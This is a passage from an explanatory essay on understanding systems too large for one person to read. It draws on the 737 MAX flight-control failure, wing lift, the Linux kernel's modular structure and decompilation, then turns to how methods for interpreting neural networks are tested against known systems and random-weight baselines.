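MCAS can be described in a paragraph, so its size can't explain why people didn't recognise the danger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine non-US aviation authorities, points to how the knowledge was divided among people. Boeing first designed the software for tight turns at high speed, then adapted it to low speeds and made it much more forceful. Engineers did not consistently update the safety documents to match. The documents were extensive but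 fragmented, and none that Boeing submitted to the FAA evaluated MCAS as one complete function.

The rules also did not require the manufacturer to examine the sensor. When a manufacturer modifies an existing airliner, it has to examine each change and everything the change affects, but the sensor was the same as on the previous model and MCAS had no effect on it. The danger came from the sensor's effect on MCAS, so the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommends that manufacturers also examine whatever affects a change.

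Other people never got the information they needed. Somebody removed MCAS from the draft of the pilots' operating manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilots' training needs was not fully aware of what the software did. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees, as is normal, but its own engineers knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

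In 2020 the US House Transportation Committee published a report on the crashes that describes what some people at Boeing knew. A company test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to recognise and respond to an MCAS activation, and had found the situation catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. According to Krisher (2020), four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 one employee with this authority had raised concerns inside Boeing, including about repeated activations. These concerns did not reach the FAA or lead to adequate design changes.

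The committee also accuses Boeing of concealment, in a report written by the majority party's staff. Concealment is a different problem from complexity, because a dishonest company can hide a fault even in something as simple as a kitchen scale. But the gap in the rules would have existed even if everyone had been honest. Hardwig's argument also requires good reasons for trusting the people who have the evidence. The FAA's engineers were too little involved with MCAS to have such reasons. It would therefore be wrong to say that the FAA and Boeing together knew it was safe, and between them they had most of the evidence that it was not.

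These failures are rare. In the five years before the review, there was about one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Dividing the knowledge usually works, at least where people have learned from decades of experience which parts affect which.

### Why the wing lifts

One might expect anybody who understands an airliner to be able to say why it stays up. The most popular explanation wrongly assumes that air passing over a wing must reach the rear edge at the same time as air passing under it. Because the air above has further to go along the curved top, it would have to move faster, and faster air has lower pressure. The last step is roughly right, but in *How Do Wings Work?* (2003), the engineer Holger Babinsky shows with pulses of smoke that the air above arrives first.

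The account also gives far too little lift. A 777 that weighs 230,000 kilograms and has about 428 square metres of wing needs an average of about 5,300 pascals more pressure below the wing than above it. Suppose the path over the top is 2% longer and the airplane is taking off at 80 metres per second, so that the air above would have to move at 81.6. The standard formula for the difference in pressure, with air at 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, gives:

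```
½ × 1.2 × (81.6² − 80²) = 155 pascals
```

This is about 3% of what the airplane needs.

A better account is that the wing pushes air down, so the air pushes the wing up. This is true, but it doesn't explain why air above the wing, which the wing isn't pushing, also turns downwards. Doug McLean, a former Boeing engineer, argues in *Understanding Aerodynamics* (2012) that pressure and motion sustain each other. Differences in pressure make the air speed up and turn, and the air's resistance to those changes maintains the differences in pressure. Any explanation that derives one from the other is therefore incomplete.

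The equations for the flow of air around a wing have been settled since the nineteenth century. They apply Newton's laws to small volumes of air, and engineers solve approximate versions of them by computer to find the lift of wings that nobody has built. The headline of Ed Regis's 2020 article in *Scientific American*, *No One Can Explain Why Planes Stay in the Air*, is therefore misleading. Experts do disagree about how to put the result into words, and about what a simplified theory should assume. If one ignores the air's friction, infinitely many patterns of flow fit the same wing. Theorists usually pick the one in which air leaves the sharp rear edge smoothly. In *A Variational Theory of Lift* (2022), Cody Gonzalez and Haithem Taha propose a more general principle for choosing.

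People can evidently predict something very well without agreeing on an intuitive explanation of it. But the equations for airflow are short, hold for every wing, and support rules a pilot can use, such as that tilting the wing up increases lift until the air stops following the wing's surface. The arithmetic of a neuron is even shorter and holds for every network, yet nobody can use it to work out whether a photograph shows a dog without also having the weights.

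### How far the comparison goes

With access to Boeing's documents, a person could look up almost any part of a 777 and follow the description. She could not follow everything, since reading the 2.5 million new lines of software at ten seconds a line would take about three and a half working years. She could predict what would happen if one flight computer failed, because engineers have written it down and tested it. Her predictions would be less reliable for a change that affects parts described in different documents, as the sensor on the 737 MAX shows.

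She couldn't build the airplane either, though the organisation can. Its descriptions are accurate enough that when workers lowered the first 777's wings and centre section into place, the 63.8-metre assembly was only 0.69 millimetres out of line. Engineers can also calculate the lift and test a wing until it breaks to see how much strength it has to spare. But they learned from operating the airplane how reliably it leaves on time, much as one learns a network's accuracy by sampling.

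A team can understand something too large for any one member to understand, as Boeing's engineers do with an airliner. But those engineers wrote most of the airliner's description before it existed, then built it to match. Researchers have to describe a language model after its weights are finished. A team of 140 could read all the neuron descriptions in about five weeks, but they would have no specification of what one neuron is supposed to send another, and little idea which team members needed to discuss their findings with each other.

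## The Linux kernel and other software too large to read

Boeing's engineers specified most of the 777 before they built it, but many large programs grow for decades without a complete specification. The Linux kernel is one of the biggest. A kernel is the central part of an operating system and shares a computer's processor, memory and devices among all the other programs. Linus Torvalds wrote the first version of Linux in 1991, and it now runs on Android phones and most web servers. Like a trained network, the kernel consists entirely of information that anyone can copy and inspect, and it is far too large for one person to read.

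### Fifty years of reading

The Linux kernel had 41.6 million lines on 1 November 2026, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026), though other counts differ by a million or two. About 31.4 million of these lines are code, 5.0 million are comments (notes for human readers that the computer ignores), and the rest are blank. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 101,000 hours, or just over 50 working years, to read the code and comments. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) puts the kernel's growth at around 400,000 lines every two months, more than three times the 120,000 she would read in that time.

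As with the rivets in the 777, the total line count makes the kernel look harder to explain than it is. The largest component, the driver for AMD's graphics chips, has nearly 6.4 million lines, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). Much of it only names numbered locations in the hardware, and nobody needs to read those lines in order. Each computer also uses only the drivers for its own devices.

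Linux 7.3, released in October 2026, contains changes by 3,021 developers, 807 of them contributing for the first time, as Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*. They can work without knowing most of one another's code because the kernel comes with a directory, the *List of maintainers*, of who looks after what. An older count by LWN, a site that covers Linux development, found 2,280 entries. Each entry lists the files it covers, the people responsible for them and usually a mailing list. The entry for one old network card covers a single file. Each entry also has a status. "Supported" means that somebody is paid to look after the code, "Odd Fixes" that its maintainer has little time for it, and "Orphan" that it has no maintainer.

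A developer who changes a file can run a script that looks up whom to send the change to. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, other developers comment on the change first. If the maintainer accepts it, it goes into the maintainer's copy of the kernel, and then into a shared copy where people can check whether it conflicts with anyone else's work. It must go through these steps before it can reach the main version, which Torvalds manages.

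### How the kernel reads a file

Suppose a program needs the first 4,096 bytes of a file on a solid-state disk. In simplified form, the kernel goes through these steps, with the names of some of the functions involved:

1. `vfs_read` checks that the program has opened the file for reading and has somewhere valid to put the data.
2. It calls the reading function that belongs to the file's filesystem, which is the scheme for arranging files on the disk. For the common filesystem ext4, this is `ext4_file_read_iter`.
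3. `filemap_read` looks for the data in the part of memory where the kernel keeps recently used pieces of files. If the data is there, the kernel copies it to the program and skips the other steps.
4. Otherwise, ext4 works out which blocks of the disk hold the data.
5. `submit_bio` hands over a request for those blocks, which the kernel may combine with other requests.
6. The disk's driver turns the request into a command that this type of disk accepts. When the data arrives, the kernel copies it to the program.

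In the second step, `vfs_read` finds the function it needs in a table that every filesystem fills in. The table is an interface, a fixed way for one part of a program to use another. Somebody reading `vfs_read` can stop at the table, because she knows that the function listed there will read from the file, whether the file is on a disk or on another computer. Someone writing a new filesystem can fill in the table without changing `vfs_read`. Function names help a reader guess what each function does before she reads it, and comments often explain why an odd-looking line is there. The analysis *Linux Kernel 7.1-rc2* sorts the kernel's 63,353 source files into 16 large subsystems, which interact mostly through files that declare such interfaces.

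The computer scientist David Parnas (1972) gave the classic argument for this style in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. Parnas compared two designs for a program that makes an index of titles. For "The Old Man", the program also lists "Old Man The" and "Man The Old", then sorts all the lines alphabetically. The obvious design has one part for each stage: reading the titles, rotating them, sorting them and printing them. But every part relies on how the titles are stored in memory, so changing the storage means changing every part. In the second design, one part stores the titles and the others can access them only by calling its functions, so only that part has to change. Parnas called this information hiding and recommended that each part hide one decision the programmers might later reverse.

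Hiding information can go wrong when the hidden part turns out to matter. Databases use a function called `fsync` to make sure that the kernel has written data to the disk. In 2018 the developers of the database PostgreSQL learned that if `fsync` reported a failure on Linux, a second attempt could report success even though the data was lost. Their understanding of the interface had been reasonable but wrong. As with the 737 MAX, each side could make sense of its own part of the system.

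### How far a change can spread

MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, roughly measured how well a program hides information by listing which files use which others, then following the chains. Their measure, propagation cost, is the share of the program that a change to an average file could affect. Suppose a program has four files. A uses B, B uses C, and D stands alone. A change to C could affect A, B and C itself. A change to B could affect A and B, and a change to A or D could affect only that file. That makes 7 of the 16 possible pairs, so the propagation cost is 44%. If C also used A, a change to A, B or C could affect all three, and the propagation cost would rise to 63%.

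They compared an early version of the Mozilla web browser, which a company had developed, with a version of Linux from about the same time. Each had about 1,700 files. The propagation cost was about 17% for Mozilla and 5% for Linux, so a change to an average file could reach roughly 290 files in the browser and 90 in the kernel. Later in 1998, Mozilla's developers reorganised their program to make it more modular, and its propagation cost fell to under 3%.

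A browser and a kernel do different jobs, so the first comparison is hard to interpret. The redesign is better evidence. Mozilla was still a browser afterwards, so its earlier tangle of dependencies had come from how people built it. In *Hidden Structure*, Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak later examined 1,286 releases of 17 programs. Most had one large core of files that all depended on one another, directly or through other files. The size of the core varied widely, even among programs with the same function.

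*System design and the cost of architectural complexity* examined eight versions of one company's product and estimated that differences in how tangled the code's structure was could account for a threefold rise in defect density and a 50% drop in programmers' productivity.

The same calculation gives a large but uninformative number for a neural network. A neuron in Qwen3-32B can affect every neuron in later layers, so the propagation cost for a single token is about 49%. When the model reads the token it has just produced, its last layers can affect its first, and the figure rises to nearly 100%. In ARC's 16-unit network, every unit feeds into every other, so the figure is 100%. Networks with random weights would get the same scores, so the scores don't measure what training has done.

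The measure works for software because programmers leave out most of the possible connections, but a neural network has nearly all of them. If we ignored the weak ones, the result would depend on the cutoff we chose, and it might still be high. Suppose each neuron noticeably affected just ten neurons in the next layer. After five layers, a single neuron would have 100,000 effects, in a model with 25,600 neurons per layer. The model could have separate parts only if these effects overlapped a great deal or faded. Tracing single answers shows that most connections hardly matter for a given prompt, but another prompt may depend on different ones. These traces therefore may not cover everything the model might do, whereas a kernel developer's list of dependencies covers everything the kernel might do.

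### What the builders know

Some of what a programmer needs to know may not be in the code. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a program's builders have a theory of it that they cannot fully write down. Someone with this theory can explain how the program relates to the work it is for and why each part is the way it is, and can see how to add something new. Seeing how to add something depends on noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and Naur doubted that any rules could capture such resemblances.

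Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the processor. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group had the code, full documentation and the first group's advice, but several of its proposals still ignored facilities the compiler already had and added patches that would have spoiled the design. The first group spotted this at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without that guidance, Naur found the original structure still visible but made useless by later additions.

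Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it continues to run, and that nobody can rebuild the theory from the text alone. He advised starting again instead. A couple of examples can't support so strong a conclusion, though other engineers have noticed the same problem. *Technical Debt in Large Systems* (Sturtevant, 2013) lists lost information, especially about what the designers intended, among the reasons large systems are hard to maintain.

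Linux has outlasted many of its contributors, but they have never all left at once, so it isn't a clear counterexample. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) reports that 333 of the 2,141 developers who worked on Linux 6.19 were new. Their changes went through maintainers who could tell them why the code was as it was. Naur thought that newcomers acquire a theory this way, by working closely with those who have it. Where nobody looks after the code, it may be safer to delete it. *Kernel 7.1* (Raman, 2026) reports that kernel developers removed over 140,000 lines of obsolete network drivers in 2026, after AI tools had led to a stream of security bug reports.

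A newcomer who can question the maintainers can do well on the five tests if she keeps to one part of the kernel. She can find out what nearly any file is for. She could follow a read from the program to the disk in a few days, and she could predict what would happen if a filesystem left its reading function out of the table. She would have much more trouble predicting every effect of a change to the kernel's memory management, which almost everything uses.

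She couldn't rewrite today's kernel, but Torvalds's first version had only about 10,000 lines, and students write small kernels of similar size. She could often explain a difference in performance without being able to calculate it. In one benchmark of Linux 7.3, for example, a shorter code path for small reads and writes raised ext4's speed from 1.92 million to 2.19 million operations per second. The shorter path saves time because it does less work, but the developers got the figures by running the code.

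### Recovering source code

Researchers who study networks have often compared their work to the harder task of understanding a program without its source code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program, its design to the processor that runs the program, and its neurons or features to the program's variables. On this view, somebody who wants to understand a network should work as a reverse engineer does, from the instructions back to something a person could have written.

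A compiler discards the comments and usually most of the names, and it often changes the arithmetic too. Processors are slow at division, so it may translate a division by 5 like this:

```
source     price / 5
compiled   multiply price by 3,435,973,837,
           then drop the last 34 binary digits
```

Dropping the last 34 binary digits divides a number by 17,179,869,184 and rounds down. A price of 100 multiplied by 3,435,973,837 becomes 343,597,383,700, and dropping the digits leaves 20. The multiplier looks meaningless to someone who doesn't know the trick, but an experienced reverse engineer recognises it and writes "divide by 5". The weights of the addition network looked similarly meaningless until Nanda and colleagues recognised the waves in them.

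For years, volunteers have reconstructed the source code of old video games by writing code, compiling it with the compiler the original developers used, and comparing the result with the game byte by byte. In 2026 AI agents took over much of this work. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, October 2026) reports that hobbyists using AI were reconstructing games that would once have taken teams of volunteers years. The hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that month that it would close because AI had broken the community side of the work. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, October 2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because a program can automatically compare their attempts with the original.

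However, the comparison checks only what the compiler keeps. If an agent calls a variable `gravity` when it stores the player's score, every compiled byte still matches. Names and comments, which tell a person what the code is for, need a separate check. A volunteer who spends weeks on one function will probably work out its purpose, but someone whose agent finishes it overnight may learn very little. By Naur's standard, the agent has recovered the program's text without giving anyone its theory.

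A trained network never had a readable version, unlike the game, whose developers wrote source code in terms they understood. Someone reverse-engineering the game can hope to find something like that source code. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, notes how odd it is that researchers have to reverse-engineer networks they made themselves, when people usually reverse-engineer a product because somebody else made it and won't tell them how. Researchers have to do this because training chose the weights.

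The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2017) suggests in *Software 2.0* that the training data is the source code and that training compiles it into a network. This fairly describes how engineers work, since they often improve a network by changing its data, but it doesn't give the reverse engineer anything to recover. A programmer can usually tell which lines of source code produced a group of instructions. In training, however, each example slightly changes a great many weights, and many examples affect any given weight. Someone with all the training text would still not know how Haiku adds 36 and 59.

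Some networks do have source code. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short, readable programs into the weights of a transformer, so that researchers can test their methods on networks whose workings they already know. The addition network had no source code, but researchers could still write some for it. Even if they did the same for a larger network, no byte-by-byte comparison could show that they had finished, so they would have to decide how close a match to accept.

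### Checked but not read

AI now writes a lot of ordinary source code too. Its names and interfaces make this code much easier to explain than a network's weights, but perhaps no person has a theory of it. The kernel's developers have tried to prevent this. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* explains that, under their rules, contributors should mark changes that AI helped with, and only a human may sign off a change. About 5% of the changes in Linux 7.2 carried the mark, according to OMG! Ubuntu (2026). TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* describes AI tools mainly as finding bugs, which people then fix.

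Even this is a lot for the maintainers to handle. Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the networking code, estimated that a third to a half of the 648 changes waiting for a later release looked like minor AI-driven fixes and cleanups. Vaughan-Nichols quotes him as saying the maintainers are "completely overwhelmed" and use several AI models to help with their reviews.

Some companies have gone much further. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reports from a securities filing that each Anthropic engineer's daily output of code was over 45 times what it had been in 2024. If an engineer needed half an hour to read a day's code in 2024, reading 45 times as much would take more than 22 hours. People can't be reading it all with the same care, so they have to rely more on reviews by other AI models and on automatic tests, which only show that the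 code works in the cases somebody thought to try.

For mathematical proofs, a computer can check every case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

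At ten seconds a line, a person would need almost 24 working years to read it. They can know that the theorem is true without doing so if they read the statement at the end and the definitions it uses, to make sure that it is the Riemann hypothesis, and confirm that the checking program works. This is far stronger than testing, but it is possible only because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove. Nobody can state as precisely what it would mean for a language model to answer well.

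Five days after the first version, a second appeared with 76,000 lines, which a person could read in a little over five weeks. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that it also passes the computer's checks. The first version was more than 220 times longer than it had to be, so at least in this case, the size of what an AI produced was a poor guide to how long an explanation had to be. Gyges predicts that some advanced AI systems, by contrast, will contain so little waste that the only correct explanation of them is the entire system. Even the shorter proof would be a strange way to learn why the hypothesis is true, because someone could confirm every step and still not know which ones contained the new idea or whether it would help with any other problem.

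## Methods of explanation tested on a microprocessor

An explanation of a network or a brain is much harder to check than a computer proof, because usually nobody knows the true answer. But researchers can test their methods on a system that people already understand and see whether the methods produce the known answer.

### How to repair a radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio, which has about a hundred components, with the methods they use on cells. They buy many identical working radios and remove one component at a time. Removing a certain wire stops the music. This wire is the only link to a long extendable object, which they name the Most Important Component. Another laboratory finds that some radios need a graphite object instead, and names it the Really Important Component. The two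 laboratories argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object a radio needs. An engineer would probably have recognised the objects as two aerials and seen that the switch selects between them.

Lazebnik's biologists could replace a burnt-out part, but they would struggle with a radio that was out of tune, because its parts would look normal and be connected correctly. Lazebnik thinks engineers do better because their circuit diagrams follow fixed rules and include quantities, while biologists draw arrows between proteins.

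### Three games on one chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested methods from neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors were connected. Their simulation of the chip was accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording used it to run ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and analysed the results as if they had recorded them from a brain.

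Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the parts of the chip it needs. The numbers are in registers, which each hold eight binary digits. An arithmetic unit adds them, the result goes to a register or back to memory, and the chip fetches the next instruction. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Most computer science students learn how this works, so Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation would look like.

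They began with the chip's wiring because neuroscientists are mapping the complete wiring of some animals' nervous systems. An algorithm sorted the transistors around three registers into types by their connections. One type stored digits, two others mostly changed 1s to 0s and 0s to 1s, and another controlled when the registers exchanged data with the rest of the chip. These groups exist, but the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and nothing in the result suggests that the chip follows instructions.

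Next they damaged the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first picture of each game. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. For another 200 transistors, the damage stopped two games, for 186 it stopped only one, and for the rest it made no difference. Someone who trusted this method might wrongly conclude that a transistor was dedicated to *Donkey Kong* because damaging it stopped only that game.

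### The *Donkey Kong* transistor

A small invented example shows the mistake. To add two binary numbers, a chip starts with the rightmost column, as people do with decimal numbers. If the column contains two 1s, the chip writes 0 and carries a 1 to the next column. The carry comes from an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Suppose a damaged transistor holds the output of the rightmost AND gate at 0, and each game has to do one sum while it starts:

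```
                 sum          intact chip   damaged chip
Donkey Kong      011 + 001    100  (4)      010  (2)
Space Invaders   010 + 001    011  (3)      011  (3)
Pitfall          100 + 001    101  (5)      101  (5)
```

Only *Donkey Kong* gets a wrong answer, so only it fails. The experiment correctly shows that the game needs this transistor. But the transistor carries a 1, and *Space Invaders* would also fail if it had to add 3 and 1. Knowing about the carry lets someone predict which sums will go wrong in any game, including a fourth one, which they couldn't do if they thought the transistor was specific to *Donkey Kong*.

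### Signals that look like a brain's

Neuroscientists often describe a nerve cell by its tuning curve, which shows how its firing rate varies with, say, the brightness of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as one firing, and compared each transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses, but none of the five shown in the paper is directly related to brightness. Those transistors were probably busier at some stages of the game than at others, and the stages differed in brightness.

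They also looked for transistors that switched on together. Among 64 transistors, most pairs showed hardly any correlation, which suggests that each acts independently. But the number that switched on at the same moment varied in a way it would not if they were independent. Recordings from nerve cells show the same combination, and neuroscientists have hoped to use it to learn how the cells interact, yet a chip made of ordinary gates produces it too.

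Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over regions of the chip and found rhythms much like those in brain recordings, although in the chip they are by-products with no function. They then used the averages to estimate which regions influence which. The method correctly found some influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, where the chip collects results. But for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

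Finally, Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns that rise and fall over time. Two patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. This method came closest to the real design, because both signals matter to how the chip works. But they could recognise the signals only because they already had a list of 25 known signals to compare with the patterns. Knowing that the chip has a clock and uses memory also doesn't explain how it adds two numbers.

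### Is the comparison fair?

Jonas and Kording accept that the differences between a chip and a brain should make people cautious about comparing them. Nerve cells are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than a transistor, and they evolved without a designer. A brain can also survive the loss of single cells, whereas more than half of the chip's transistors were each needed for at least one game to run. But many of the differences make the chip easier to study, because it is small, it always does the same thing in the same situation, and an experimenter can change any part of it. Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect methods that fail on the chip to do better on a brain. This is convincing for tuning curves and single-part damage, but we may learn more from averages over regions in a brain if neighbouring cells do similar work.

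The games were also a poor way to study the chip. Starting a game uses much of the chip at once, and nobody played the games because the simulation was too slow and had no joystick. If the chip had repeated a single addition, the effects of damaging an adder would have been much easier to interpret. Jonas and Kording agree, but they deliberately wrote no such program because neuroscientists can't make an animal perform just one kind of computation. By contrast, researchers who study artificial networks can test a model on sums alone, as Ameisen and colleagues did with Haiku.

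A better strategy might have succeeded too. Jonas and Kording say that if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for them, much as Nanda and colleagues recognised the waves in the addition network. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests describing the chip one module at a time and then combining the descriptions, but points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of them. A good scientist would also have tested the *Donkey Kong* transistor on more games. The experiment therefore doesn't show that neuroscience could never explain the chip, and Jonas and Kording conclude only that neuroscientists "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking".

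### Networks built from known programs

Researchers can run the same kind of test on an artificial network if they already know how it works. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues built, makes this possible by turning a program into a network, so researchers can check explanations of the network against the program.

Some methods pass this kind of test. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested an automatic method that removes connections a network doesn't seem to need. They tried it on two compiled networks, one that calculated what proportion of the symbols in a text were the letter x and one that reversed lists. The method recovered both circuits perfectly, with 10 connections in the first and 15 in the second.

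Compiled networks may be too easy a test, though. Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero and that none of their features overlap. They therefore trained more natural networks to imitate the compiled ones, rewarding each chosen part for behaving like its counterpart and penalising all the other parts for affecting the output. The resulting weights look much like those of ordinary networks, but researchers still know which part does what.

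Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave 84 of these networks to AI agents. The agents received some examples of inputs and outputs, knew which parts mattered, and had to work out what each part did by experimenting on it. In one network, one part marks every x and the next averages the marks. The agents that did best at describing the overall task were right for 83% of the networks, but their descriptions of single parts averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 1 (correct). The lower score is a better measure of how well the agents explained the mechanism, because the examples alone may reveal the task. When the agents had to choose a part's role from five categories, the best were right 79% of the time, while always choosing the most common category would have been right 44% of the time. The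 failures came more often from experiments that were incomplete or didn't run than from bad first guesses. Newer models may do better.

An explanation can also score well without being accurate. Researchers usually score a circuit by replacing the activity in the rest of the network, for instance with activity from another prompt, and measuring how close the output stays to the original. This gives the circuit inputs it would never normally receive. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that automatic methods had found in ordinary language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher score was worse at reproducing the model's answers to new prompts.

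The choice of replacement can greatly affect which circuit scores higher. For one network with a known mechanism, Geng and colleagues compared the true circuit with altered versions of it. When they replaced the rest of the network's activity with zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in 72% of the comparisons, although on average it matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often. When they used activity from other prompts instead, it scored higher in only about 1%. Their measure of which circuit is worse also relies on activity from other prompts, so even this check isn't entirely independent of the method.

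### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional scenes, because the researchers had tested many places without allowing for chance. If 1,000 places each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will appear to respond.

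The equivalent for AI is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If a method finds a learned mechanism there, the finding is false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many such cases and adds experiments with probes. A probe is a simple formula, trained on labelled examples, that predicts something from a network's activations. Probes on the language model BERT could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones much better than guessing, whichever layer they used. But for every layer, probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights did about as well, and the trained model's advantage was never statistically significant. The probes' success therefore doesn't show that BERT had learned to represent the mood of a text, though many people would take it as evidence of that.

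This can happen because even a random network gives each word its own list of numbers. A probe can learn which lists belong to words like "boring", although the network has learned nothing about boredom. To count as a real finding, the result for the trained network has to beat the results for the random ones. The chance of a false alarm is estimated as:

```
(1 + number of random networks that do at least as well)
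--------------------------------------------------------
           (1 + number of random networks)
```

If none of 100 random networks does as well, this is 1/101, or about 1%.

Some findings hold up when researchers compare trained layers with random ones. In another experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Probes on the model's word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and they still explained about 38% after the embeddings had passed through layers with random weights. The trained layers eventually did clearly better than the random ones, so the model had learned some geography in those layers, but most of what the probes found was already in the embeddings.

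Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained the autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A second model then wrote descriptions of the features and used them to predict when each feature would be active. In many settings, the predictions were about as accurate for the randomised models as for the trained ones, especially for the larger models.

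These descriptions can be accurate, because many features in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens and were easy to describe correctly. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract ideas. The score therefore measures whether a description fits a feature, and provides little evidence about whether the network learned anything worth explaining.

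### An explanation supplied by the translator

Another method starts with a possible algorithm and looks for its steps in the network. For example, a model that reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". One step of the algorithm could be to record which name occurs twice. Researchers look for activations that correspond to this record, replace them with those from another prompt, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This is a stricter test than checking only whether the model answers correctly.

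However, the result depends on how the researchers translate activations into steps of the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation can be as complicated as one likes. They also matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the task with the names, and the predictions were right 100% of the time. A perfect match can therefore come from the translation rather than the network, just as a big enough codebook can turn any string of letters into a line of Shakespeare.

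Limiting the translation to weighted sums avoids this problem, but it would miss information that some networks may store in more complicated ways. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

### Several explanations for one circuit

Even in a trained network, more than one explanation may fit the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a tiny example. A circuit has one input, either 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one copy is 1, so the output always equals the input.

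Someone who switches A off, holding it at 0, finds that the output is still right and concludes that B does the work. Someone who switches B off concludes that A does. Both have found a circuit that gives the right output every time, and the two are equally simple, so a preference for simple explanations can't decide between them. Forcing a part to 1 while the input is 0 does:

| Experiment | Real output | Predicted if only A matters | Predicted if only B matters | Predicted if both matter |
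|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Statisticians call a question non-identifiable if the available evidence fits more than one answer. More varied experiments can help, as they do here, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish between the explanations.

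Even small networks can have an enormous number of explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined a network with two layers of three units that does the same job as the nine-number network. It contained 85 circuits that could each do the job perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit in terms of logic gates. Across many such networks, the median number of explanations rose from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer explanations, so the problem may be less severe in networks that perform more tasks, but nobody can count a language model's explanations to check.

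Some philosophers would accept any explanation that lets people predict and control a system. Physicists use two formulations of mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results. But the explanations of the OR circuit make different predictions. If its output caused harm, an engineer who believed only A mattered would remove A, and the harm would continue.

### Which of the five tests can catch a false explanation

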